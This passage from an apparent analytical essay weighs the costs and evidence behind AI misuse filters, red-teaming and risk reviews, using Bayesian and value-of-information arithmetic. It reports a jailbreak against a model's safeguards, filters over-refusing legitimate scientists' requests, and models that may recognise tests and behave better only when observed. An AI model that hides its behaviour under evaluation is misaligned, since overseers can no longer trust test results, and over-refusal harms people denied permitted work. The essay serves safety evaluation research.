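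The middle case also differs from the probability-weighted average, which the rule requires. Suppose the developer gives the middle case a 99% chance and the high case a 1% chance. The expected number of attacks averted rises from 0.001 to about 0.0013 a year, and the break-even harm cost falls from 15 billion to about 11.5 billion dollars. If the high case instead has a 10% chance, the break-even figure is about 3.7 billion dollars, at which even the 5% computing bill would be worth paying. Most of the disagreement about this filter is over how likely the high case is. That case implies one such attack every 50 years even without AI, which seems rather pessimistic given that nobody outside a government has yet succeeded at one.

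### Judging a new filter by what it adds

A developer that already has a filter should compare a better one against it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* allows this comparison because it tests four designs, including a rebuilt version of the old filter. Paid testers attacked each design, and the researchers counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

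| Design | Vulnerabilities / test queries | Computing (old design = 100) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 / 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides together | 2 / 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one when needed | 5 / 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 1 / 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These counts are tiny, so the posterior is wide again. With a flat prior on each vulnerability rate, the probability that the final design has a lower rate than the old one is about 0.88, and the probability that it at least halves the rate is about 0.57. The improvement is therefore likely, but less certain than the earlier 82-point fall, which was practically certain. The comparison is also imperfect because the testers faced different Claude models and, in some rounds, different questions and payments.

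This uncertainty matters little for the final design. That design uses less than a twentieth of the computing of the filter it would replace and refuses fewer requests, so the incremental cost of switching is negative. A developer should switch unless it expects the new filter to be so much worse at blocking misuse that the added risk outweighs the savings.

The single classifier in the second row is a harder choice. On the invented developer's traffic, it costs about 359 million dollars a year, against 244 million for the old design. Suppose it removes 0.6 of the uplift, compared with 0.5 for the old design. With the other inputs at their middle values, it averts 0.0012 attacks a year, so its break-even harm cost is about 300 billion dollars. But it averts only 0.0002 more attacks a year than the old design and costs 115 million dollars more, so the break-even for replacing the old design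 is 575 billion. If the harm would cost 400 billion, the new classifier looks worth buying when judged on its own, but the extra protection it adds over the old design isn't worth the extra cost.

The probability that the final design has a lower vulnerability rate than the design in the row above it is about 0.58, only slightly better than even. The final design saves about 58 million dollars of computing a year but refuses 1.4 million more requests, so it is the better choice unless a wrong refusal costs more than about 41 dollars.

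An incremental change can also stop nearly all of an attack but prevent almost no harm. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. But Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the classifier removed almost none of the uplift. It may still have been an excellent decision for Anthropic, which got its product back on sale, but that benefit belongs in a calculation of the company's private costs, not in H.

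### Checking a few requests more carefully

The final design is cheap because it doesn't examine every request equally closely. The added cost of an expensive check is

share of requests checked × cost of the check relative to an ordinary request

If a check costs 100 times as much as answering a request and runs on 0.1% of traffic, it adds 0.001 × 100 = 10% to the cost of answering all requests. For the invented developer, that is 100 million dollars a year, ten times the computing bill for the whole successor filter. If the check cost 10 times as much as answering a request, it would add 1%.

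The same arithmetic applies to the last two designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the first, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. Together they use 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final design replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving the paper reports.

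The expensive check can't catch an attack that the cheap first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise that above 90%. If a developer instead picked 0.1% of requests at random for the expensive check, it would catch at most 0.1% of attacks.

### Pricing over-refusal

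A single figure of 1 dollar per refusal ignores differences between the users refused. The 2025 filter added 0.38% to refusals overall, but it blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. Suppose a tenth of the successor's 5 million refusals each cost a professional 50 dollars of work, and the rest each cost a user 10 cents. Refusals would then cost about 25 million dollars a year instead of 5 million, and the middle break-even harm cost would rise from 15 billion dollars to about 35 billion.

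On its 2026 models, Anthropic has tried to make each false alarm less disruptive. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the filter sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, and told the user. Anthropic set the filter to catch far more requests, including most about biology and chemistry, and reported that it acted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

A much broader filter is justified only if users lose very little when their requests are rerouted. With H at 50 billion dollars, the narrow successor averts 50 million dollars of expected harm a year with 5 million refusals, or 10 dollars per refusal. Suppose a broader version flags 5% of requests, or 500 million a year, and removes all the remaining uplift. It averts another 50 million dollars of harm by flagging 495 million more requests, or about 10 cents per additional request. If a weaker answer loses the user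 more than 10 cents of value, the developer should keep the narrow filter. With an uplift ratio of 3 instead of 1.4, that threshold rises to about 50 cents. A much more capable model can therefore justify a much broader filter, which is essentially Anthropic's argument. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards at all.

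The losses fall unevenly here too. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to its help pages, Anthropic also bills customers for requests that the biology filter blocks before any answer appears, a policy meant to make coordinated attacks expensive. Some researchers therefore pay for requests blocked by mistake. Requests blocked at that stage by most other filters are free.

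Safeguards also make the model less useful to people who aren't working on anything dangerous. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), compares Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are also one model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity filter reacted to tasks unrelated to hacking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the safeguards refused or rerouted some of their prompts.

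A user who doesn't know about a restriction can't work around it. Fable 5 also had a filter for requests about building advanced AI models, and at first users couldn't see when it acted. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised, made the filter visible and warned that users might see more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

Rerouting also changes the filter's benefit. According to paddo's post, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. A developer should therefore calculate s from the uplift that the weaker model still gives an attacker.

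Letting vetted professionals past the filter may be the improvement that sacrifices the least, because so much of the filter's burden falls on them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programs through which organizations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply to use the less restricted model. However, a vetted insider could still misuse it. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks and would presumably have passed the vetting.

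### Several mitigations and one budget

A developer with a fixed safety budget can rank mitigations by cost per attack averted, which equals the break-even harm cost, and buy them in order, starting with the lowest. The following example assumes a budget of 25 million dollars a year, and only the filter's figures come from the calculation above.

| Mitigation | Cost per year | Attacks averted per year | Cost per attack averted |
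|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring accounts and banning attackers | 5 million dollars | 0.0005 | 10 billion dollars |
| Successor filter | 15 million dollars | 0.001 | 15 billion dollars |
| Identity checks for biology users | 7 million dollars | 0.0004 | 17.5 billion dollars |
| Expensive check on 0.1% of requests | 10 million dollars | 0.0002 | 50 billion dollars |

The developer buys the monitoring and the filter for 20 million dollars and can't afford anything else. But the attacks averted by each can be added together only if the two mitigations stop different attackers. Suppose the filter would also stop half of the attacks that monitoring prevents. Once the developer has monitoring, the filter reduces the expected number of attacks by only 0.00075 more, at 20 billion dollars per attack averted, and ranks below the identity checks.

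Following the new ranking mechanically would be a mistake. After paying for monitoring and identity checks, the developer would have 13 million dollars left, too little for the filter, so it would buy the expensive check. These three mitigations would avert 0.0011 attacks a year for 22 million dollars, but monitoring and the filter would avert 0.00125 for 20 million. With only a handful of mitigations, it is easier to list every affordable combination and pick the one that averts the most harm.

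A developer can also use the ranking to check whether its budget is large enough. If an attack would cost 50 billion dollars, identity checks at 17.5 billion per attack averted are worth buying, and a developer that can't afford them should raise its budget. If it refuses, it is in effect valuing the attack at less than 17.5 billion.

### Whether to adopt it

The best argument for adopting the successor is that it needs only about 1% more computing and refuses only one request in 2,000. That is little to give up even for a remote chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a developer can switch the filter off within hours if it disappoints. The filter may not even be a net cost. The calculation has compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but a responsible developer wouldn't release a dangerous enough model unfiltered, so a good filter lets it sell a model it would otherwise hold back.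 Anthropic writes that without its broad biology filter, Fable 5 would have arrived weeks or months later. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November 2026 the company stopped releasing new advanced models to the public so that its safeguards could catch up.

The first argument for skipping the filter is that it prevents little harm. In the middle column, it averts 0.001 attacks a year, each killing 5,000 people, so it saves five lives a year on average. It saves fewer if attackers can get the same help from an open model, or from a competitor that has dropped its filter to save money. Amodei worries about competitors defecting in this way. The filter also obstructs people developing vaccines and treatments. If it slowed medical research enough to cause six more deaths a year, which nobody would trace back to the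 filter, it would do more harm than good.

This objection seems weak against the narrow successor. A refusal rate of one in 2,000 probably doesn't delay medicine by that much, even if many of the refusals affect biologists, and the developer could exempt verified researchers. The objection is much stronger against a filter that denies nearly all professional biologists the best available model. For that filter, the developer needs either good evidence that the model's uplift is far above 1.4 or a verification program that quickly restores researchers' access.

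## Deciding whether to pay for more red-teaming

In the filter example, another 50,000 attack prompts would not have changed the decision, however precise the result. But red-teaming can also be worth the money if the testers find faults that the developer then repairs. A developer should value the repairs and the evidence separately, because a test can be good for one and poor for the other. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to choose its next attack. The system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of attacks did, but its results don't estimate how often a model fails in real use.

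### Faults found and fixed

A repair lowers risk like any other mitigation, so the same break-even calculation applies once it includes the chance of finding a fault. Suppose a round of red-teaming costs $200,000 and has a 40% chance of finding a serious fault. Repairing the fault costs another $100,000 and lowers the yearly probability of the harmful event by 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is $240,000 and the expected risk reduction is 0.0004, so the break-even harm cost is $600 million. If a second round has only a 10% chance of finding a similar fault, its break-even harm cost is $2.1 billion.

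Later rounds of red-teaming seem to find less. *ARES* (2026) tested a system that automatically finds and repairs faults in a model. In the first round, 63.5% of its attempts exposed a vulnerability, and after the repairs 4.3% did. Many of the remaining failures were ambiguous cases, and *ARES* argues that removing them would typically make the model refuse far more legitimate requests. But the 4.3% partly reflects the method used, and a team that attacks the model differently might still find many vulnerabilities.

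For this decision, finding a fault has no value unless someone repairs it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a company whose evaluators reported findings every two weeks, while the company changed its live system only three times. After a release in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The paper interprets this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, although bundling many repairs into each release would produce the same pattern. A developer with a long list of known faults should probably hire engineers before hiring more testers.

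### What better evidence is worth

The *value of information* is how much expected loss falls because further evidence could change the decision. To derive it, imagine that somebody could tell the developer the true Δ. The developer would then adopt the mitigation whenever HΔ was greater than C and skip it otherwise. Without that knowledge, it has to make one choice based on the average. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two expected gains:

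mean of max(HΔ − C, 0) − max(H × mean of Δ − C, 0)

In an earlier example, H was 1,000 dollars, C was 20 dollars, and the reduction was equally likely to be 0 or 6 percentage points. Adopting gains 10 dollars on average. A developer that knew the true reduction would gain 40 dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, or 20 dollars on average. The knowledge is therefore worth the extra 10 dollars. If the reduction were certain to be 3 points, adopting would still gain 10 dollars, but there would be nothing to learn. So the width of the posterior affects how much a developer should pay for evidence, even though it doesn't affect which choice is better today.

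In the running example, where successful attacks fell from 100 to 70 in 1,000, knowing Δ exactly is worth about 0.005 H per attempt if C/H is 0.03. That ratio is close to break-even, so the developer has about an even chance of choosing wrongly. If C/H is 0.01, knowing Δ exactly is worth only about 0.0003 H per attempt, because the filter's benefit almost certainly exceeds its cost.

A real test is worth less than perfect knowledge because it leaves some uncertainty. The following table compares perfect knowledge with a second test of 1,000 attempts per arm. It assumes that each successful attack costs 50 dollars and that the filter will face a million attack attempts over the next year, after which the developer will replace the filter.

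| C/H | Best choice now | Perfect knowledge | Second test | Expected loss per week without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Adopt | 15,000 dollars | 1,900 dollars | 19,000 dollars |
| 0.02 | Adopt | 76,000 dollars | 29,000 dollars | 9,600 dollars |
| 0.03 | Nearly even | 250,000 dollars | 175,000 dollars | almost nothing |

Suppose the second test costs 10,000 dollars. It is easily worth buying when C/H is 0.03. When C/H is 0.01, perfect knowledge would be worth more than 10,000 dollars, but the test isn't, because a second result would rarely be bad enough to reverse the decision. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) treats the value of perfect information only as an upper limit on what research is worth. Research that costs more than that limit isn't worth doing, but if a study costs less, the decision-maker still has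 to estimate the value of that particular study.

These figures are also based on independent attempts. With the design effect of 3.4 used earlier, perfect knowledge at a C/H of 0.01 is worth about eight times as much, because the developer knows less than it thought. The figures are proportional to the number of attempts the filter will face. Fenwick and colleagues warn that such totals can depend heavily on how long the decision stays relevant, and that published medical studies often use 10 to 20 years without a clear reason. If a developer will replace its filter in six months, every figure in the table except the weekly loss is halved.

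A developer should also ask which unknown quantity is most worth paying to study. The most uncertain one is not always the most valuable to study, because learning about it may not change the decision. In the successor-filter example, the share of the uplift removed didn't affect the choice, but the uplift ratio did. If that ratio is 1.1 instead of 1.4, skipping the filter saves $2.5 million a year. With a one-in-three chance of that, knowing the ratio for certain is worth about $830,000 a year. The largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million and left a wide range of possible ratios, so a single developer might not recover the cost of another trial, though several developers sharing the cost might.

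A small study of a narrow question is sometimes worth paying for even when a large study would be wasteful. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examined an operation for complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. Few patients need it, so perfect information was worth only about 11 million pounds in Britain, too little to justify a large, long trial. But most of the uncertainty was about deaths from the operation itself, which a study with a short follow-up could measure.

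### The cost of waiting

The last column of the table shows what the developer loses if it leaves the filter off while it tests. At a C/H of 0.02, the second test is worth 19,000 dollars more than it costs, and two weeks without the filter would cancel that gain. At 0.01, even one day's delay costs more than the test is worth. Waiting costs almost nothing near break-even, where evidence is also most valuable.

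If the developer instead holds back the whole model until the tests are finished, the company and its users lose the benefits of having it during the delay. That loss could be far greater than the testers' pay.

*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* compares the health gained from better evidence with the health lost while waiting for it. In its hypothetical case, 500 patients a year need treatment, and a trial of a promising new drug would take two years to report. Patients would gain 435.5 years of healthy life from the better decision that follows the trial and lose 127.4 from going without the drug in the meantime, so the regulator should wait. The 127.4 figure counts only the health lost during those two years, which is right if patients can still have the drug afterwards. If the 900 patients who go without it can never have it, they lose almost 0.9 years each on average, or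 nearly 800 in total. That is more than the better decision would gain, so the regulator should approve the drug immediately. Harm from a misused model is more like the second case, because a filter adopted later doesn't help people who have already been harmed.

A mitigation can be tested without delaying its adoption. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* considered a self-testing programme and a three-year study of how well it worked. Compared with running the programme with no study, running both together would save 12,400 more years of healthy life, while delaying the programme until the study's results were available would save 19,900 fewer.

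### When the testers find nothing

The tests discussed so far produced some successful attacks, but testers may find none for the most dangerous requests. The developer then has to decide whether that result is enough to justify releasing the model. Kaur shows how the answer depends on the size of the test and the costs of the two possible mistakes.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under *elevated risk*, the model gives a harmful response to a share p of prompts, and under *acceptable risk* it does so half as often. O is the prior odds of elevated risk, and L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. Releasing has the lower expected loss when

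probability of elevated risk × L ≤ probability of acceptable risk

so the odds of elevated risk after the test must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal O multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O)

For n independent prompts with no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With L at 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01. The table compares the number of clean prompts needed to reach τ with what a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts would achieve.

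| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clean prompts required | Probability of elevated risk after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 49% |

The probability starts at 50%, and for the rarer harms a clean run of AdvBench barely changes it. Kaur calculates that if the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds of elevated risk. For such harms, the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

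The number of clean prompts required depends on the assumptions. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, it falls from 915 to 478 if the developer starts with only a 10% probability of elevated risk. It falls from 915 to 459 if the acceptable model would never give a harmful response, rather than giving one half as often. The prompts must also resemble those that real attackers use, because a clean result on one kind of prompt sets no upper limit on the harm rate for another.

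A single failure in 520 prompts can be reassuring. If elevated risk means failing on 1 prompt in 100, we would expect about five failures, so one failure favours the safer hypothesis. If it means failing on 1 in 1,000, one failure favours elevated risk, but only by a factor of about 1.5.

When no attacks succeed, the prior, which represents the developer's beliefs before the test, also strongly affects the estimated harm rate. After 520 prompts with no harmful responses, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 1 in 522. A Beta(1, 999) prior, with a mean of one harmful response in 1,000, gives 1 in 1,520. The expected loss without a mitigation differs by the same factor of about three, so the developer should report the result under both priors.

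### Skilled testers and fixed prompts

A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on the team's *discrimination*, which is how much more often it succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one. Suppose a team would get a harmful response from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to get one, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list to learn as much. Three independent failures by such teams would meet the threshold of 0.01.

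Now suppose a second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones. Its attack success rate looks as impressive as the first team's, but each failure raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures by this team are weaker evidence than one by the first. This can happen if the team counts trivial or widely available answers as harmful, since almost any model will provide some of those.

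Kaur's rates are illustrative and were not measured on real teams. To measure the first rate, a developer needs to test the team on a *positive control*, a model already known to be dangerous, and record how often the team exposes it. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The other rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. Even a team that exposes the control every time may still miss the real danger if a model recognises the test and hides its abilities.

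Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial because its prompts share the same testers and ideas. If the team has overlooked a weakness, the last of 100 prompts will probably miss it too, so counting the prompts separately would make one campaign that found nothing look like overwhelming evidence of safety. A second trial requires different testers who haven't seen the first team's notes or, if the testing is automated, a fresh run with no memory of the first.

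### When to stop testing

A developer doesn't have to fix the size of a test in advance. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute for checking results as they arrive and stopping when the estimate is precise enough. By default, testing stops when the 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. The method applies both to repeated attempts at one question and to the average over a group of questions, which is estimated with a hierarchical model. Testing can also end early if the interval stops getting noticeably narrower.

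Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran all 2,000 or so attempts and recorded where the rule would have stopped, to compare the shortened test with the full one. The rule would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The rule would have skipped a larger share of attempts for continuous scores than for pass-or-fail ones, because each continuous score carries more information.

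The rule is less suitable for deciding whether to adopt a mitigation, because it doesn't account for the decision the estimate will inform. In the running example, a simple version would stop after about 680 attempts without the filter and 490 with it, regardless of the filter's cost. That is too few attempts if C/H is 0.03 and more than necessary if C/H is very low.

Rare harms are a bigger problem. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's method multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval itself must be less than 1 percentage point wide. With a uniform prior, about 350 clean attempts would be enough, far fewer than the 9,204 that Kaur's calculation requires for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The nine settings didn't test this adjustment because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

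A stopping rule based on expected loss would fit the decision better. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) traces this approach to Chernoff's work in 1961. After each result, the decision-maker compares stopping with paying for one more observation and keeping the option to continue. In the running example, where the second test costs 10,000 dollars and delay costs nothing, the test is worth buying if C/H is between about 0.016 and 0.044. If C/H is lower, the developer should adopt the filter without the test, and if it is higher, skip both. As evidence accumulates, the range narrows towards the break-even ratio. A developer who looks only one batch ahead may stop testing too early, because several batches together may change a decision that no single batch could.

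A mitigation can be worth adopting on weak evidence. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) works through a company's decision to launch a product change, with ten chances to look at the data. Because the costs favoured launching, it was the best choice even when the data were only 0.42 times as probable if the change worked as they would be if it did nothing. The threshold fell further as the deadline approached and waiting became less useful. Similarly weak evidence might be enough to justify a cheap filter against a serious harm.

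Most of the savings from shortening evaluations come from easy cases. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten them, notes that comparing two closely matched models may require almost the whole benchmark. A developer should therefore not promise an 80% saving on a test of two similar filters.

### Adopt, skip, test or adopt provisionally

Health services often choose between approving a treatment, rejecting it, approving it while research continues, and offering it only to patients in a study. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that the choice depends on whether the treatment looks cost-effective, whether approval would prevent the research, and whether approval would commit money that nobody could recover.

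A misuse filter usually passes both of these tests. After switching the filter on for users, the developer can keep running attacks on copies of the model with and without it, and can switch it off within hours. Some evidence, such as how many chemists complain about refusals, is easier to collect once the filter is running. If the filter looks worth its cost but more testing is also worthwhile, the developer should therefore adopt it provisionally and keep measuring.

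Suppose retraining a model costs 2 million dollars and would prevent 100,000 dollars of expected harm a week, but there is a 30% chance that a four-week test would show it does nothing. Waiting for the test saves 600,000 dollars on average and allows 400,000 dollars of expected harm, so the developer should wait if the test costs less than 200,000 dollars. If the test took eight weeks, waiting would allow 800,000 dollars of expected harm, so the developer should retrain immediately.

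Claxton and colleagues also find that it can make sense to adopt something that does not look worth its cost, if only real use can provide the evidence and that evidence is worth more than the expected loss from using it. An AI developer would usually do this by trying a filter on a small share of users, much as a regulator might in a supervised sandbox.

The whole decision can then follow these steps:

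1. Compare C/H with the posterior mean of Δ. This gives the best choice if no more evidence is coming.
2. Calculate what perfect information would be worth for as long as the decision will last. If the cheapest useful test costs more than that, adopt or skip now.
3. Otherwise, value the particular tests on offer, counting both the faults they might lead the developer to repair and the decisions they might change. Subtract the cost of testing and any delay. If two tests are about equally informative, choose the less burdensome one, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends. If no test is worth its cost, adopt or skip now.
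4. If a test is worthwhile and the mitigation looks worth its cost, adopt it provisionally while testing. Wait only if adoption would spoil the test or commit unrecoverable costs, and if waiting would save more than the harm it allows.
5. If a test is worthwhile but the mitigation doesn't look worth its cost, test first and leave the mitigation off, except for a limited trial where only real use can provide the evidence.
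6. Before adopting anything provisionally, set a date for the review and write down what result would end it. Fenwick and colleagues warn that health services find wasteful or harmful practices difficult to eliminate once they have adopted them, and a filter that nobody has a reason to switch off could easily last just as long.

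## Objections and rival decision rules

Every step in that procedure starts from the posterior mean of Δ. For a harm that has never happened, the posterior depends mostly on the prior, and two sensible people can have priors that lead to opposite decisions.

### When the prior decides

Suppose a filter costs $100 million a year and halves the yearly risk of an attack that would cost $50 billion. C/H is 0.002, so the filter is worth adopting if the risk without it is above 0.004 a year, or 1 in 250. One analyst expects such an attack about once in 100 years, which is close to Righetti's estimate for lone attackers with help from AI. A second analyst expects one once in 1,000 years, because nobody outside a government has ever carried one out.

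If each analyst's uncertainty about the yearly rate follows an exponential distribution, an expected rate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in (100 + T) after T years without an attack. After two such years, the first analyst expects the filter to lower the yearly risk by about 0.0049 and adopts it. The second expects a reduction of 0.0005 and skips it. The first analyst would skip it only after 150 years without an attack.

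A critic could fairly say that the posterior here is just an opinion in mathematical notation. The best reply is that the analysts now know they disagree only on whether the yearly risk is above 1 in 250, since they accept the same costs and the same effect for the filter. Testing more attack prompts can't settle that, but a study of past plots might help a little.

They can also test a prior by working out how imagined evidence would change it. If an attack happened in the second year, the second analyst's expected rate would only double, to about 1 in 500, and the filter would still fail. Hardly anyone would keep that view after a real attack, so the second analyst is probably less sure than the prior implies. If this analyst gave a 10% weight to the first analyst's prior, the filter would still fail today, but after an attack the expected rate would rise to about 1 in 90 and the filter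 would easily pass.

A regulator that can't settle on a prior could choose to act only when every prior in a stated set leads to the same decision. With these two priors, it would adopt the filter if C/H were below 0.0005 and reject it if C/H were above 0.0049. Within the tenfold range between those values, the regulator would follow its default. A single optimistic prior could therefore block the filter if the default is no filter, while a single pessimistic prior could preserve it if the default is to keep it.

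The regulator therefore needs a reason for its default, and it can get one by comparing the sizes of the possible mistakes. Skipping the filter loses about 145 million dollars a year if the first analyst is right, while adopting it loses about 75 million if the second is right. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smaller worst mistake, which here is adoption. But the rule doesn't account for how plausible each prior is, and anyone can change the result by adding a more extreme prior, so the regulator should choose the set of priors before it sees the test results.

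### Developers choose the inputs

In the running example, the probability of at least a two-point reduction ranged from about one half to 0.88, depending on the prior, the treatment of similar prompts and whether an old test counted. A developer chooses all of these, along with δ and the attacks. It also pays for the mitigation but bears only part of the harm.

A developer benefits from making a filter look effective if it wants to release a model, and from making it look weak if it wants to stop paying for the filter. A reviewer could catch some of this bias by checking whether the developer uses the same estimate in its safety case and its budget.

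Registering the choices in advance would further reduce the developer's freedom. Before the test, the developer would give an outside body its attack families, number of attempts, grader, priors, δ, γ and range for C/H, and say which results would lead it to adopt or skip the mitigation. It could still depart from the plan, for example if a new kind of attack appeared halfway through, provided it also reported the planned analysis. Registration doesn't help much against a badly chosen test. A developer could also run private pilots and register only a plan it already knew would succeed, so the outside body would need a log of every test.

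Outside reviewers can find flaws in a developer's evidence and add their own, as METR did in reviewing Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models internally. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

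Better access for reviewers doesn't necessarily help anyone else. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. A regulator that trusts METR can learn something from these statements but can't recompute a posterior. As a compromise, the reviewer could run the break-even calculation on the private data under its own priors and publish the range of answers, which would probably reveal little to competitors.

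### Models that recognise tests

Review and registration can't help if the test measures the wrong behaviour. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose an AI agent takes a harmful action in 4% of test runs before safety training and 1% afterwards, a measured reduction of 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the trained model recognises 75% of the tests and never takes the harmful action in those. Its rate in the remaining tests must then be 4%, the same as before training. The training may have taught the model only to recognise tests, in which case the true Δ in ordinary use would be zero. Running another 100,000 tests would give a very narrow posterior, but it would still be centred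 near 3 percentage points.

If w is the share of tests the trained model recognises, its rate in ordinary use is the measured rate divided by (1 − w). The developer can give w a prior and include it in the calculation. If every value from 0 to 0.75 is equally likely, the expected rate in use is about 1.85%, and the mean reduction falls from 3 percentage points to 2.15. Further tests of the same kind can't narrow the uncertainty about w, but monitoring real use might. The correction assumes that the original model never recognised a test. If it sometimes did, its true rate was above 4%, and training reduced the rate by more than 2.15 points. The correction also assumes that the trained model behaves no worse in use than in tests it doesn't recognise. If it does behave worse, the reduction was smaller.

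A separate misuse filter has less scope for this because it only sorts text, but its effect in use can still differ from its test performance, for example if it doesn't run on all traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The filter's Δ for those chats was zero, whatever its attack success rate was. If a filter covers 90% of the routes an attacker might use, the developer should cut Δ by a tenth, and by more if attackers are likely to find an uncovered route.

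### METR's October review

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

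The reason for the low risk matters for a break-even calculation, because a safeguard can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of causing a disaster that would cost 1 trillion dollars. A safeguard that halves this chance is worth at most 50 million dollars. If the next model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the same safeguard is worth up to 5 billion dollars. A developer that judged the safeguard by this year's risk alone could cancel it just before its value rose.

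The calculation can't show that the risk is low, because the risk is one of its inputs. "Low" is also too vague, since it could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and halving the first risk is worth a hundred times as much as halving the second. A year without a disaster is little evidence of how well the safeguards work if the models weren't capable of causing one. METR's finding is therefore a good reason to pay for better evidence before more capable models arrive, but it is weak evidence that the existing safeguards are what kept people safe.

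### Anthropic's pretraining delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a much more expensive kind of mitigation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

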